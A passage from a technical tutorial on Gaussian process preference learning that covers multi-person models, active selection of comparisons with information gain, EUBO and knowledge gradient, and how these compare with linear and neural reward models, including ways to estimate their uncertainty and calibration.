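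The consensus mattered most for workers who had given few answers. Leaving it out reduced accuracy for individuals from 72% to 68% overall, but accuracy for workers with more than 50 training comparisons was 74% either way. Like the shared Gaussian prior, the consensus can therefore lead to wrong predictions about an unusual person who has answered few questions.

### Types of people

A mixture prior assigns each person to a type. In the simplest version, everyone of the same type has the same utility function:

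uⱼ(x) = v_c(x), where c is person j's type

Abbasnejad, Sanner and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Community-Based Preferences via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, give each type its own Gaussian process. They use a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the number of types grow with the data. Given everyone else's types, the probability that a person belongs to an existing type is proportional to

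(number of other people of that type) × (probability of the person's answers under that type)

For a new type, a constant replaces the number of people, and the original Gaussian process prior gives the probability of the answers. The constant controls how readily the model creates new types.

Suppose that 90% of people belong to a type whose utility for a exceeds that for b by 1, and the other 10% to a type with the opposite preference. With √2 σ = 1, a person of the smaller type usually says b ≻ a. The model's probability for her true type rises from 10% to 37% after one such answer, 76% after two and 94% after three. A few well-chosen answers can therefore identify a person's type, although a small type takes more evidence to identify.

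Abbasnejad and colleagues report that their method is as accurate as earlier multi-person Gaussian process methods, and that the computation it requires grows linearly with the number of people. Simpson and Gurevych object that distinct types prevent a model from sharing information between people whose tastes overlap only partly. For example, two people might agree about jazz but disagree about opera. A weighted mix of functions can represent this with one function for each genre, while a mixture of types needs a type for every combination of tastes. Peters and Ketter's model, described earlier, reduces this problem by adding individual deviations to each group's utility function.

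Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, use types to choose between designs with many conflicting goals. A chemical plant, for example, might have to balance profit, emissions and toxicity. Each type, which they call an archetype, has a set of weights on the goals. The probability of an answer averages over the types:

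P(a ≻ b) = Σ_c η_c Φ( (U_c(a) − U_c(b)) / (√2 σ) )

Here η_c is the share of type c and U_c is its utility function. The Gaussian processes predict how well untested designs meet each goal, while the utility functions are parametric, with one weight per goal. The model assigns a type to each comparison rather than to each person, so it can describe a population or one person whose priorities change. However, it doesn't use information about which answers came from the same person, which would help identify that person's type.

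The researchers tested the method on simulated answers. In a plastics-production problem with 10,000 designs and seven goals, three types represented economic, environmental and health priorities, with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. After about 20 rounds, the estimated shares were close to these values, though the estimate for the smallest type remained slightly too low. Across the experiments, the method found better designs than methods that assumed a single utility function. In one comparison, its utility loss relative to the best design was 0.282, compared with 0.697 for a single-utility method.

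When the simulated answers all came from one type, a single-utility method did best. Allowing too few types merged similar ones, and allowing too many slowed learning, but neither changed the final result much. The researchers have not yet tested the method with real decision-makers.

The method recommends the design with the highest average utility across types, which assumes that the types' utilities are on a common scale. In the simulations, all types used the same formula and noise level. If real groups differ in how consistently they answer, their utilities will be on different scales.

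### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ most in how they treat a person who has not yet answered any questions. The table covers the basic version of each model.

| Design | Information about people | Start for a new person | Growth of cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint person-item kernel | Features that predict preferences | Prediction from her features | Cube of all answers | Treats people with similar features as having similar tastes |
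| Shared functions | Answers; features optional | Even odds unless she has features | Linear in people and pairs with inducing points | Can't predict the first answer from others' agreement |
| Item factors and personal Gaussian process | Answers only | Average utilities and learned covariance | Linear in people; cube of each person's answers | New items have no learned factors |
| Consensus and shared functions | Answers; features optional | Consensus | Fixed per update | Consensus dominates for unusual people with few answers |
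| Types with a utility function each | Answers only | Average over types, weighted by their shares | Linear in people | Misses small types and partly overlapping tastes |

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still often fit a separate model to each person when personalising devices. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) uses Chu and Ghahramani's model to tune a self-driving car to one user's taste. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) also fits each user separately, but uses one Gaussian process over both the device's settings and the conditions in which the user wears it. This resembles the joint model of Bonilla and colleagues, with conditions in place of people. Dubey and colleagues, among others, still use mixture priors, and some neural reward models give each person their own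 mix of shared functions.

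## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

After each answer, a program can use the posterior to choose the most useful comparison to ask for next. Researchers call this active learning. It is most valuable when answers are hard to get, as in a hearing clinic.

The most useful comparison depends on the aim. To predict a listener's choice between any two settings, a program must learn her whole utility function, including which of two poor settings she dislikes less. If the aim is only to find her favourite setting, the program can stop asking about the poor ones.

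### Information gain

For the first aim, Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the program ask the question that removes the most uncertainty about the utility function on average. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If an answer has probability p of going one way, its entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain. Write y for the answer to a candidate question. The information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of u:

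H[u] − E_y H[u | y]

This is hard to compute directly, because u has a value for every possible item, and the program would need a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate question. However, the expression is also the mutual information between u and y, which is symmetric. On average, the answer reveals as much about the function as the function would reveal about the answer. The gain therefore equals

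H[y] − E_u H[y | u]

The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer. The second is the entropy that would remain if we knew the utility function, averaged over the posterior. Both are entropies of a two-way answer, and the same posterior can be used for every candidate question.

The second term matters when two questions both have a predicted probability of 50%. Suppose √2 σ = 1. If the model is certain that a listener is indifferent between a and b, even someone who knew her utility function could predict her answer no better than chance. Both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. If instead the utility difference is equally likely to be 3 or −3, she has a strong preference in an unknown direction. The first term is still 1 bit, but someone who knew the function could predict her answer with 99.9% confidence, so the second term is 0.015 bits and the gain is 0.985 bits.

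A simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the question whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. It treats these two questions alike, so it may keep choosing pairs that sound the same to the listener.

With a Gaussian posterior, both terms have simple formulas. Let the utility difference have posterior mean m and variance v. The predicted probability is p = Φ(m/√(v + 1)), and the first term is h(p). For the second, Houlsby and colleagues replaced the curve h(Φ(d)) with exp(−d²/(π ln 2)), which differs from it by less than 0.003. Averaging over the posterior gives

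E_u H[y | u] ≈ √(c/(v + c)) × exp(−m²/(2(v + c))), with c = (π ln 2)/2 ≈ 1.09

The table gives the values of these formulas for the three-item example after the single answer 1 ≻ 0, using the Laplace approximation. It includes the distant item at position 10.

| Next question | Probability that the first item wins | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy given u | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
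| 1 or 0 | 0.635 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 2 or 1 | 0.513 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 or 0 | 0.619 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 10 or 0 | 0.550 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Of these four questions, uncertainty sampling would choose question 2 or question 1. The items being compared there are neighbours, so their utilities are probably similar and the answer will depend largely on noise. Information gain favours the question about item 10, because the model has no information about that item yet.

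Houlsby and colleagues tested the rule on three regression data sets converted into comparisons, and the model learned faster than it did with random questions. The rule's performance also depends on the posterior approximation. On a cancer classification data set, the question it chose with a Laplace posterior carried about 40% less information than the best one available, compared with about 7% less with expectation propagation. The first few choices were sometimes poor, possibly because the researchers kept the hyperparameters fixed. They suggest asking a few random questions first and then fitting the hyperparameters.

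Other likelihoods can make the calculation harder. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses information gain in a model with a just noticeable difference, where it can only estimate the gain. To choose each question, it runs a separate search with 10 random trials and 25 further steps.

### Other people as a committee

A clinic with data from earlier patients can choose questions more cheaply. In their 2013 experiments, Birlutiu and colleagues used the models of earlier people as a committee. A question is worth asking if the committee members disagree about the answer and the new person's own model is still undecided. Their Committee criterion gives each question the score

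(average divergence of the members' predictions from the committee's average prediction) − γ × (divergence of the new person's prediction from the same average)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The modeller chooses γ according to how similar people are. Suppose the utility difference between settings a and b is 2 for one earlier listener and −2 for another. The logistic formula gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 that they choose a, which average 0.5, and the first term is 0.63 bits. If the new listener's model also predicts 0.5, the second divergence is 0 and the score is 0.63. If her answers to other questions have already moved the prediction to 0.95, the second divergence is 1.20 bits, and with γ = 1 the score falls to −0.57.

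The program can compute the committee's part of the score before the new person arrives, using the mean of the hierarchical prior as the average prediction. After each answer, it only has to update the new person's predictions. A standard alternative is to choose the question with the largest expected fall in the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, a measure of a Gaussian's entropy. That requires computing a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question. In timing tests with 10 to 200 features, the Committee criterion was much faster, and its running time didn't depend on the number of features.

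Birlutiu and colleagues compared it with random questions on three data sets, always starting from the hierarchical prior. They also measured how similarly the Committee criterion and the standard criterion ranked 50 candidate questions.

| Data set | Accuracy compared with random questions | Rank correlation with the standard criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Medical documents, 50 simulated people | Higher | About 0.7 |
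| Listening study, 32 people | Considerably higher | About 0.95 |
| Art images, 32 people | Slightly higher | About 0.85 |

In the listening study, both criteria avoided pairs that sounded the same. The researchers set γ to zero because the listeners were similar. With γ = 0, the score doesn't depend on the new person's answers, so every listener would get the same questions in the same order. The gain therefore came from a good fixed questionnaire, which a clinic could use on paper without any software.

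The art data consisted of likes and dislikes instead of comparisons. Preferences for art depend only weakly on features such as colour and texture, so even a well-chosen question gave the model little information about preferences for other images.

The committee can also miss what is unusual about a person. If all the earlier listeners agreed about a pair, its score is zero or negative, so the program is unlikely to ask about it and might never detect that a new listener has the opposite preference.

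### Searching for the best item

Preferential Bayesian optimisation is active learning that aims to find the item a person likes most. The program fits a model to the answers so far, uses a formula called an acquisition function to choose the next pair of items, asks the person to compare them, and repeats. At the end, it recommends the item with the highest expected utility.

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) introduced a widely used acquisition function, the expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

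EUBO(a, b) = E[ max(u(a), u(b)) ]

If the posterior is Gaussian, with m and v again the mean and variance of u(a) − u(b), this equals

μ(b) + m Φ(m/√v) + √v φ(m/√v)

A pair's score is high if both items have high expected utilities, or if the model is very uncertain which is better. Two nearly identical items score little more than either one alone, because choosing between them gains almost nothing.

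A related rule, the knowledge gradient, measures how much an answer would improve the final recommendation. It is the expected rise in the highest expected utility of any item:

P(a ≻ b) × max_x E[u(x) | a ≻ b] + P(b ≻ a) × max_x E[u(x) | b ≻ a] − max_x μ(x)

If the person never makes mistakes, a question that maximises EUBO also maximises the knowledge gradient. To see why, suppose the program asks about a and b, and would recommend c if a wins and d if b wins. The expected utility of its recommendation is at most the expected utility of the better of c and d, which the program could achieve by asking about c and d directly and recommending the winner.

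With noisy answers, the equivalence breaks down, and researchers had thought that the knowledge gradient had no exact formula. Wu and Gardner found one in 2026 for the probit model with a Gaussian posterior. It uses the earlier formula for the expected utility of an item x after one answer, extended to means other than zero:

E[u(x) | a ≻ b] = μ(x) + (φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) × Cov(u(x), u(a) − u(b)) / √(v + 1), with τ = m/√(v + 1)

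The look-ahead step is exact, but the current posterior is still an approximation. The program searches for four items at once: the two to compare and the one to recommend after each of the two possible answers.

The next table compares the rules on the three-item example, assuming that the program can recommend only items 0, 1, 2 and 10.

| Next question | Information gain | EUBO | Knowledge gradient |
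|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 2 or 1 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 10 or 0 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 10 or 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 10 or 2 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Information gain is almost the same for all three questions about item 10. The other two rules score comparisons with item 1 or 2 higher, because item 0 has already lost and is unlikely to be the favourite. Repeating the first question would barely help the search, because item 2 would be about as good a recommendation as any whichever way the person answered.

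### Evidence from benchmarks

In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) extended EUBO to choices among more than two items. They proved that, under certain conditions, the gap in utility between the recommended item and the best one shrinks to zero faster than 1/n as the number of questions n grows. With expected improvement, the rule for numerical scores, the gap can fail to shrink to zero.

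In practice, the difference may be small. Wu and Gardner tested the rules on six functions with two to seven features. They simulated the answers, setting the noise so that 10% of comparisons among the top 1% of items came out wrong. After 100 questions, the knowledge gradient did better than EUBO, expected improvement and random questions on all but one function. The knowledge gradient remained competitive when they raised the error rate to 30%. Expected improvement was also competitive with EUBO and the knowledge gradient, despite its theoretical weakness.

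*DT-PBO* includes a test based on real preferences, using the sushi rankings described earlier. When EUBO chose the questions, a Gaussian process and a decision tree each found a person's favourite in fewer than nine questions in about 70% of cases. That is a modest reduction, because nine comparisons are always enough to find the best of ten items when the answers are consistent. The answers here were consistent because they came from each person's complete ranking.

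### The hearing-aid trial

The trial with eight hearing-aid patients is encouraging evidence for Gaussian process models, but it didn't test active choice of comparisons. Ni and colleagues let the gain in each band vary from 9 decibels below the prescription to 12 above it, in steps of 3. Patients heard a sentence of about 2.5 seconds in babble noise under two settings and chose the first, the second or "same". The program updated its model after every four comparisons, but patients compared all 28 pairs of levels within a band, so a rule for choosing questions could only have changed their order.

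All eight patients preferred their personal settings to the prescription. The researchers also tested whether the new settings made speech harder to understand, and found no harm. But each patient heard only 25 words with each setting, so the researchers could have missed a small loss.

Choosing questions actively might shorten such a session. If the answers are consistent, seven comparisons are enough to find the best of eight levels, because each of the other seven has to lose only once. Noise would raise that number, while similarities between neighbouring levels could lower it. Measuring the reduction would require a trial that compares chosen questions with random ones. In *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound*, Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues describe a mechanism that uses Bayesian optimisation to adjust hearing aids from the wearer's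 continuing input.

### Searches with many features

Finding the best item becomes much harder as the number of features grows. If each of d features runs from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two random items is d/6. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length-scale of 0.5, two items at that distance have a covariance of 0.51 for two features, 0.14 for six and 0.00002 for 32. With 32 features, an answer about one item therefore gives almost no information about a typical other item.

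Menn and colleagues compared methods that search the whole space with local methods, using simulated functions with up to 96 features. One local method searches only a region around the best item so far. The region grows when new items beat the current best several times in a row and shrinks after several failures. The local methods did better when there were many features and utility changed sharply. On very smooth functions, they could get stuck near a poor starting point, and methods that searched the whole space sometimes did better.

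Each test allowed ten questions per feature, or 640 for 64 features. At about 200 comparisons an hour, the pace of the earlier hearing-aid method, a person would need more than three hours to answer them. With EUBO, the wait per question also grew, from about half a second for six features (33 seconds for a complete run) to about eight seconds for 64 (82 minutes). Menn and colleagues point out that their simulations don't capture the inconsistency of human preferences, so these methods still need tests with people.

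### When active choice fails

A wrong model does more damage when the program also uses it to choose the questions. Suppose a linear model is fitted to the answers of a listener who likes moderate gain and dislikes both extremes equally. A program that chooses questions by information gain first asks her to compare the lowest setting with the highest, because linear utilities can differ most between those two. She answers at random, so the fitted model implies that gain hardly matters to her. The program keeps asking about the same pair and never collects the answers that would show she prefers moderate gain.

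Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analysed this problem for models that predict numbers. They divide the prediction error into three parts:

- the gap between the truth and the best function that the model can express
- the gap between that function and the one the model has learned
- an interaction, which increases the error if the two gaps tend to point in the same direction and reduces it if they point in opposite directions

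The choice of questions can't change the first part, but it affects the other two. In the experiments, choosing questions by information gain alone did worse than a rule that also favoured representative questions and questions that countered the model's bias.

A Gaussian process is more flexible than a linear model, but its kernel can also be wrong. In the *DT-PBO* tests, the decision tree beat Gaussian processes with a squared-exponential kernel on three functions with abrupt changes, and did worse on two smooth ones.

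The noise model also affects which comparisons are chosen. If it assumes no noise, the expected entropy given u is zero, and information gain becomes the same as uncertainty sampling. A program that greatly underestimates a listener's noise will therefore ask about pairs she can't tell apart. Overestimating the noise makes a program avoid close comparisons that she could have answered reliably. In one test, Wu and Gardner's knowledge gradient assumed noise when there was none, and its final result was slightly worse than EUBO's. *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a rule that accounts separately for noise and for uncertainty about the model. On comparisons made by human annotators, the rule needed fewer answers than earlier active methods.

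Choosing questions based on earlier answers does not in itself bias the posterior, because the choice depends only on answers that the model already includes. Bias can arise if the questions affect the answers. For example, a listener who hears many similar settings may tire and start guessing, and someone who faces a series of hard moral choices may simplify how she decides. Active learning can make this more likely because it tends to select difficult comparisons.

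Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose preferences changed during questioning. They compared random questions with two active methods, including information gain with a Gaussian process. With few features, information gain recovered from the change and soon did better than random questions. With many features and a drastic change, both active methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because they relied on answers from before the change.

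They found a similar limit when the simulated person used a decision tree or another rule that the model couldn't represent well. Information gain still had an advantage when close comparisons were noisier. When the weights on the features varied randomly from one answer to the next, active learning helped only if the variation was small.

Mixing in some random questions makes these failures easier to detect. Random questions also give a fairer measure of accuracy, because a program tends to choose questions whose answers it can't yet predict.

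## Comparison with parametric reward models

Researchers call a learned utility function a reward model when a program uses it as an objective, for example to plan a robot's movements or train a language model. Most reward models are parametric. In robotics they are often linear functions of a few features, and for language models they are usually large neural networks.

### Linear and neural reward models

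A linear reward model gives a robot's path x the reward

r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x)

The researcher chooses the features φ and the model learns the weights w. For a self-driving car, the features could be its speed, heading, and distances from the lane centre and the nearest car. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) learned the weights from comparisons and from demonstrations in which people moved the robot themselves. They kept a probability distribution over the weights, so a linear model can also represent uncertainty, though not about whether reward is linear in the chosen features.

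For a language model, an item is an answer to a particular prompt. Developers take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network's parameters θ to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss over m comparisons:

L(θ) = (1/m) Σₖ ln(1 + e^(−dₖ)), with dₖ = r_θ(vₖ) − r_θ(wₖ)

Here vₖ is the answer that won comparison k and wₖ is the one that lost. A comparison contributes 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.05 if the winner's reward is higher by 3, and 3.05 if it is lower by 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

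The loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the answers under the logistic formula. Chu and Ghahramani's function S(u) begins with the same kind of term but uses the probit formula. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the likelihoods in their tutorial also work with other models of utility, including neural networks. The approaches therefore differ in how they represent utility and in whether they keep a posterior or a single function.

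### What a point estimate leaves out

Training a neural reward model normally produces one set of parameters, and so a point estimate of each answer's reward. Suppose the estimated difference in reward between two answers is 3. The logistic formula then gives a probability of 0.95 that people prefer the first, whether the estimate comes from thousands of similar comparisons or from none. If the difference has a standard deviation of 3, averaging over this uncertainty lowers the probability to about 0.8.

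As with utility, comparisons determine only differences in reward unless the reward of some reference answer is known (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). When the compared answers share a prompt, as they usually do, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the loss.

This can mislead a developer who measures uncertainty by training several networks and checking how much their rewards vary. If one network gives two answers rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 6 and 5, each answer's rewards have a standard deviation of 3.5, even though both networks agree that the first answer is better by 1. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the uncertainty of a single answer's reward is ill-defined for this reason. A Gaussian process avoids the problem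 if the developer uses the variance of the difference between the two utilities, because any constant added to both cancels.

### Errors from the wrong functional form

A linear model can be badly wrong when people prefer moderate values of a feature. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues tested this in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) with a robot arm that played a version of mini-golf. The two features were the speed and angle of the shot, which were all the robot could vary. A linear function of speed and angle has its maximum at the edge of the possible range, so it can never favour a target in the middle.

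Ten people each gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, and the robot did not know these scores. Each person then answered 50 questions about which of two shots they preferred. Three models each learned from 15 of these answers, and the last five answers, to randomly chosen questions, were used to test them. The robot then played the best shot according to each model, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

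| Model | Choice of questions | Correct predictions | Average rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The first model was significantly better than the other two on both measures. The accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers in total, so the difference between 74% and 62% is six answers. The ratings are stronger evidence that the linear model had the wrong form, because even the Gaussian process with random questions led to better-rated shots on average. However, the researchers chose a task that suits a flexible model. They point out that a linear model could represent these preferences if its features were the distances to the targets, but someone would first have to tell the robot where the targets were.

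The same researchers also simulated people's answers in two tasks. In one, a car responds to another car cutting in front of it, and four features describe its path. The other, from *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), uses two features and has a robot hit a falling capsule towards one of two baskets. The true reward was either linear or quadratic, and each model learned from up to 200 comparisons. When the reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted preferences better, while the linear model's accuracy varied widely between the five runs. When the reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it.

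A linear model could also fit the polynomial rewards exactly if the researcher added squares and products of the features. This would raise the number of weights from 4 to 14 for the car and from 2 to 5 for the capsule. With a Gaussian process, the researcher doesn't need to guess which extra features matter.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) report the same user study in a longer journal version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, so it is not a replication. They add a simulated swimming robot with ten features. In that simulation, when the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was less accurate than the linear model even after 200 comparisons, although it was still improving. They attribute this to the larger number of features. The more flexible model is therefore less accurate for a given number of comparisons when the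 simple form is right, and the gap grows with the number of features.

### Number of comparisons

According to Bıyık and colleagues, neural reward models typically need tens of thousands of comparisons because they have so many parameters. Data sets for language models are at least this large. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, used sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. Some of its models started from networks that other developers had trained on 26 million comparisons.

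These numbers can't be compared directly with the 15 answers in the mini-golf study, because a reward model for text has to score responses on almost any subject, whereas the robot's shots had two features. A Gaussian process would also need many comparisons to cover that range of items.

Neural models need fewer comparisons than Gaussian processes on some problems. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tested both by using simulated comparisons to search for the minimum of the Rosenbrock function, which lies in a narrow, curved valley. With two features, the neural system's final error was 44% lower on average than the Gaussian process's. With five, the neural system needed 200 fewer comparisons to match the Gaussian process's final error.

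This evidence is limited to one function and three to five runs per test. The two systems also used different methods to select questions, so the reward model may not explain the whole difference. With ten features, the neural system was allowed up to 4,000 comparisons, which would take a person 20 hours at the pace of the earlier hearing-aid method.

Using other data alongside comparisons can reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data via Multi-Modal Surrogate Models*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) tuned the driving style of an autonomous car with a Gaussian process fitted to both a person's comparisons and a rough numerical measure of driving quality. The numerical measure takes little computation in simulation, and using it significantly reduced the number of trials that involved a person.

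### Computing cost

The computation needed to train a neural network grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, and the time it takes to score a new answer does not depend on that number. An exact Gaussian process has to store and factorise a matrix with one row per distinct item. The 62,000 comparisons in the smallest *RewardUQ* data set could involve 124,000 different answers, and their kernel matrix would have about 15 billion entries. Inducing points would make this manageable but lose some detail.

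For a few hundred comparisons, the matrix is rarely the main difficulty. In the Rosenbrock tests with ten features, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. But 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 items, and a 1,300 × 1,300 matrix takes only about 14 megabytes. The computer had 13 gigabytes, so the program must have used most of its memory for something else. With two features, the Gaussian process completed only about 850 comparisons in ten hours, or one every 42 seconds, although factorising a matrix of that size takes about a second. These limits were probably due more to the particular program than to Gaussian processes in general.

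Choosing the questions can take longer than fitting the model. Bıyık and colleagues calculated the information gain of every pair from a pool of 1,000 paths, or 499,500 pairs. This took about 83 seconds per question, or more than four and a half hours for 200 questions. They considered longer runs too computationally demanding. When they required one of the two paths to be the current favourite, only about 1,000 pairs remained to check, and each question took 0.12 seconds. This shortcut also found good paths sooner in the car and swimmer tasks, though it was worse at learning the whole reward function.

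### A network's last layer as a Gaussian process

The line between neural reward models and Gaussian processes is not sharp. The last layer of a neural reward model is linear. The rest of the network turns an answer x into a list of numbers φ(x), called an embedding, and the last layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up:

r(x) = wᵀφ(x)

Suppose that the embeddings are fixed and the weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The rewards of any finite list of answers are then linear functions of the same Gaussian weights, so they are jointly Gaussian. This is the definition of a Gaussian process, and its kernel is

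k(x, x') = φ(x)ᵀφ(x')/λ

The kernel is therefore the inner product of the learned features, divided by λ. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses this construction to predict numerical rewards with a measure of uncertainty.

The equivalence extends to training. Developers often add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. If they train only the last layer and use the penalty (λ/2)wᵀw with the summed loss, the result is exactly the peak of this Gaussian process's posterior. A Laplace approximation then supplies the missing uncertainty. The covariance matrix of the weights is H⁻¹, where

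H = λI + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) zₖzₖᵀ

Here zₖ is the winner's embedding minus the loser's, and pₖ is the fitted probability of answer k. The size of H depends only on the length of the embedding, not on the number of comparisons. Cercola and colleagues put the last layer of a language-model reward model at about 512 weights, which makes H about 512 × 512.

The model still differs from a standard Gaussian process in two ways. First, an embedding of 512 numbers allows at most 512 linearly independent reward functions, so with enough data the model can become overconfident, much as the dual representation can. Second, the network learned its features from data, but the posterior doesn't include any uncertainty about them.

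A small example shows why the features matter. Suppose that each embedding has two numbers, λ = 1, and the data contain 100 comparisons in which the two answers differ by 1 in the first number only. If people chose each side about half the time, every pₖ is close to 0.5, and the diagonal entries of H are 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26 and 1. The reward difference between two new answers then has a standard deviation of 0.20 if they differ by 1 in the first number only, and 1 if they differ by 1 in the second only. If two answers in an unfamiliar language differ in ways the network never learned to recognise, but their embeddings differ only in the first number, the model will assign their reward difference the same uncertainty as it would for familiar answers with the same embeddings.

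### Kernels on text

A squared-exponential kernel needs a measure of distance between items, and raw text has no obvious one. Suppose we represent each sentence by its word counts and use a length-scale of 2. "The treatment is safe" and "The treatment is not safe" differ by one word, so their covariance is exp(−1/8) ≈ 0.88. "The treatment is safe" and "This drug poses no danger" have no words in common, so their covariance is exp(−9/8) ≈ 0.32. The kernel gives a higher covariance to two opposite statements than to two statements with nearly the same meaning.

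Longer answers make this worse. Two long answers can easily be 200 apart in squared distance, which gives a covariance of exp(−25), or practically zero. A much longer length-scale would raise the covariance but make the opposite statements almost indistinguishable. Word counts can still work when the words are informative, and they were adequate for Chu and Ghahramani's medical documents, where the question was whether a document was relevant to a query.

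Embeddings can provide a better distance, because a trained network can give similar embeddings to answers with similar meanings. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, uses a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel on prompt embeddings to predict how often a language model will solve each prompt, a simpler task than predicting preferences.

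In *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, Li, Fu and Guo (2026) trained a language model by having it write eight answers to each prompt and scoring them with a reward model. They then moved the scores of similar answers closer together, measuring similarity with a squared-exponential kernel on the reward model's embeddings. This raised the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, by up to 6.3 percentage points.

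Embeddings from the language model being trained helped less than those from the reward model, and randomly reassigning the embeddings among the answers made training worse than using no kernel. Pulling all eight scores towards their average had little effect, so the benefit came from information about which answers were alike. The method smooths existing rewards and does not learn from comparisons, so the results support using kernels on embeddings but do not test a full Gaussian process model of preferences.

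### Uncertainty on unfamiliar answers

A useful measure of uncertainty should be higher for answers unlike those in the data. With a squared-exponential kernel, the variance returns to its prior value as an answer moves away from the data. With the inner-product kernel, the variance depends on the length and direction of the answer's embedding, so an unfamiliar answer with a short embedding can have a low variance.

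Xu and colleagues combine the two. They pass the embedding h through many functions of the form cos(aᵀh + b), with random a and b, and put a Gaussian prior on the weights of these functions. With enough functions, this closely approximates a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. They also limit the size of the weights in earlier layers (spectral normalisation), which helps keep different inputs apart. Their network takes both answers as input together and predicts the strength of the preference, which avoids the arbitrary constant.

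The model's uncertainty was higher on two unfamiliar benchmarks than on the data set it had learned from, and predictions were less accurate where it was higher. Xu and colleagues used this uncertainty to decide when to consult a slower, more expensive language model as a judge. Sending the judge the most uncertain pairs improved accuracy more than sending it the same number of random pairs, and also led to better language models after training.

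*RewardUQ* compares four other ways to estimate uncertainty:

- an ensemble of small networks that share one fixed set of embeddings
- an ensemble of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights inside the network
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the reward changes
- a Bayesian last layer with the Laplace approximation

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings on a measure that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. However, it did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both learned from the 62,000-comparison set. The size of the network and its starting point mattered more than the method. Both methods with fixed embeddings did much better when they started from a network already trained as a reward model. This fits the evidence that embeddings from reward models make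 better kernels.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often its predictions are right. For example, answers it gives an 80% chance of winning a comparison should win about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency. For the two networks examined in detail, *RewardUQ* reports errors below 0.1 for all four methods, with little difference between them. That is reasonable but not very tight, since an error of 0.1 would allow predictions of 80% to come true only 70% of the time. The researchers chose each model's settings partly for good calibration on other data, so a developer who doesn't do this may get worse results.

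The models also give upper and lower limits for each probability, and the error of these limits was below 0.01. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure only penalises limits that fail to contain the observed frequency. Limits of 0 and 1 would have no error, even though they are useless.

The limits are wider than they need to be. To find the highest plausible probability that answer a wins, *RewardUQ* combines the upper limit for a's reward with the lower limit for b's, which ignores the correlation between the two rewards. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, but the calculation treats it as 2.

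An approximation in the Bayesian last layer has the opposite effect. To save time, the researchers leave out the factor pₖ(1 − pₖ) in H, which is never more than 0.25, so each comparison counts as at least four times as informative as it is. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons, the standard deviation would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. An overall scaling factor can correct the average width, but it can't correct the widths in familiar and unfamiliar directions at the same time.

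### Models that predict a variance

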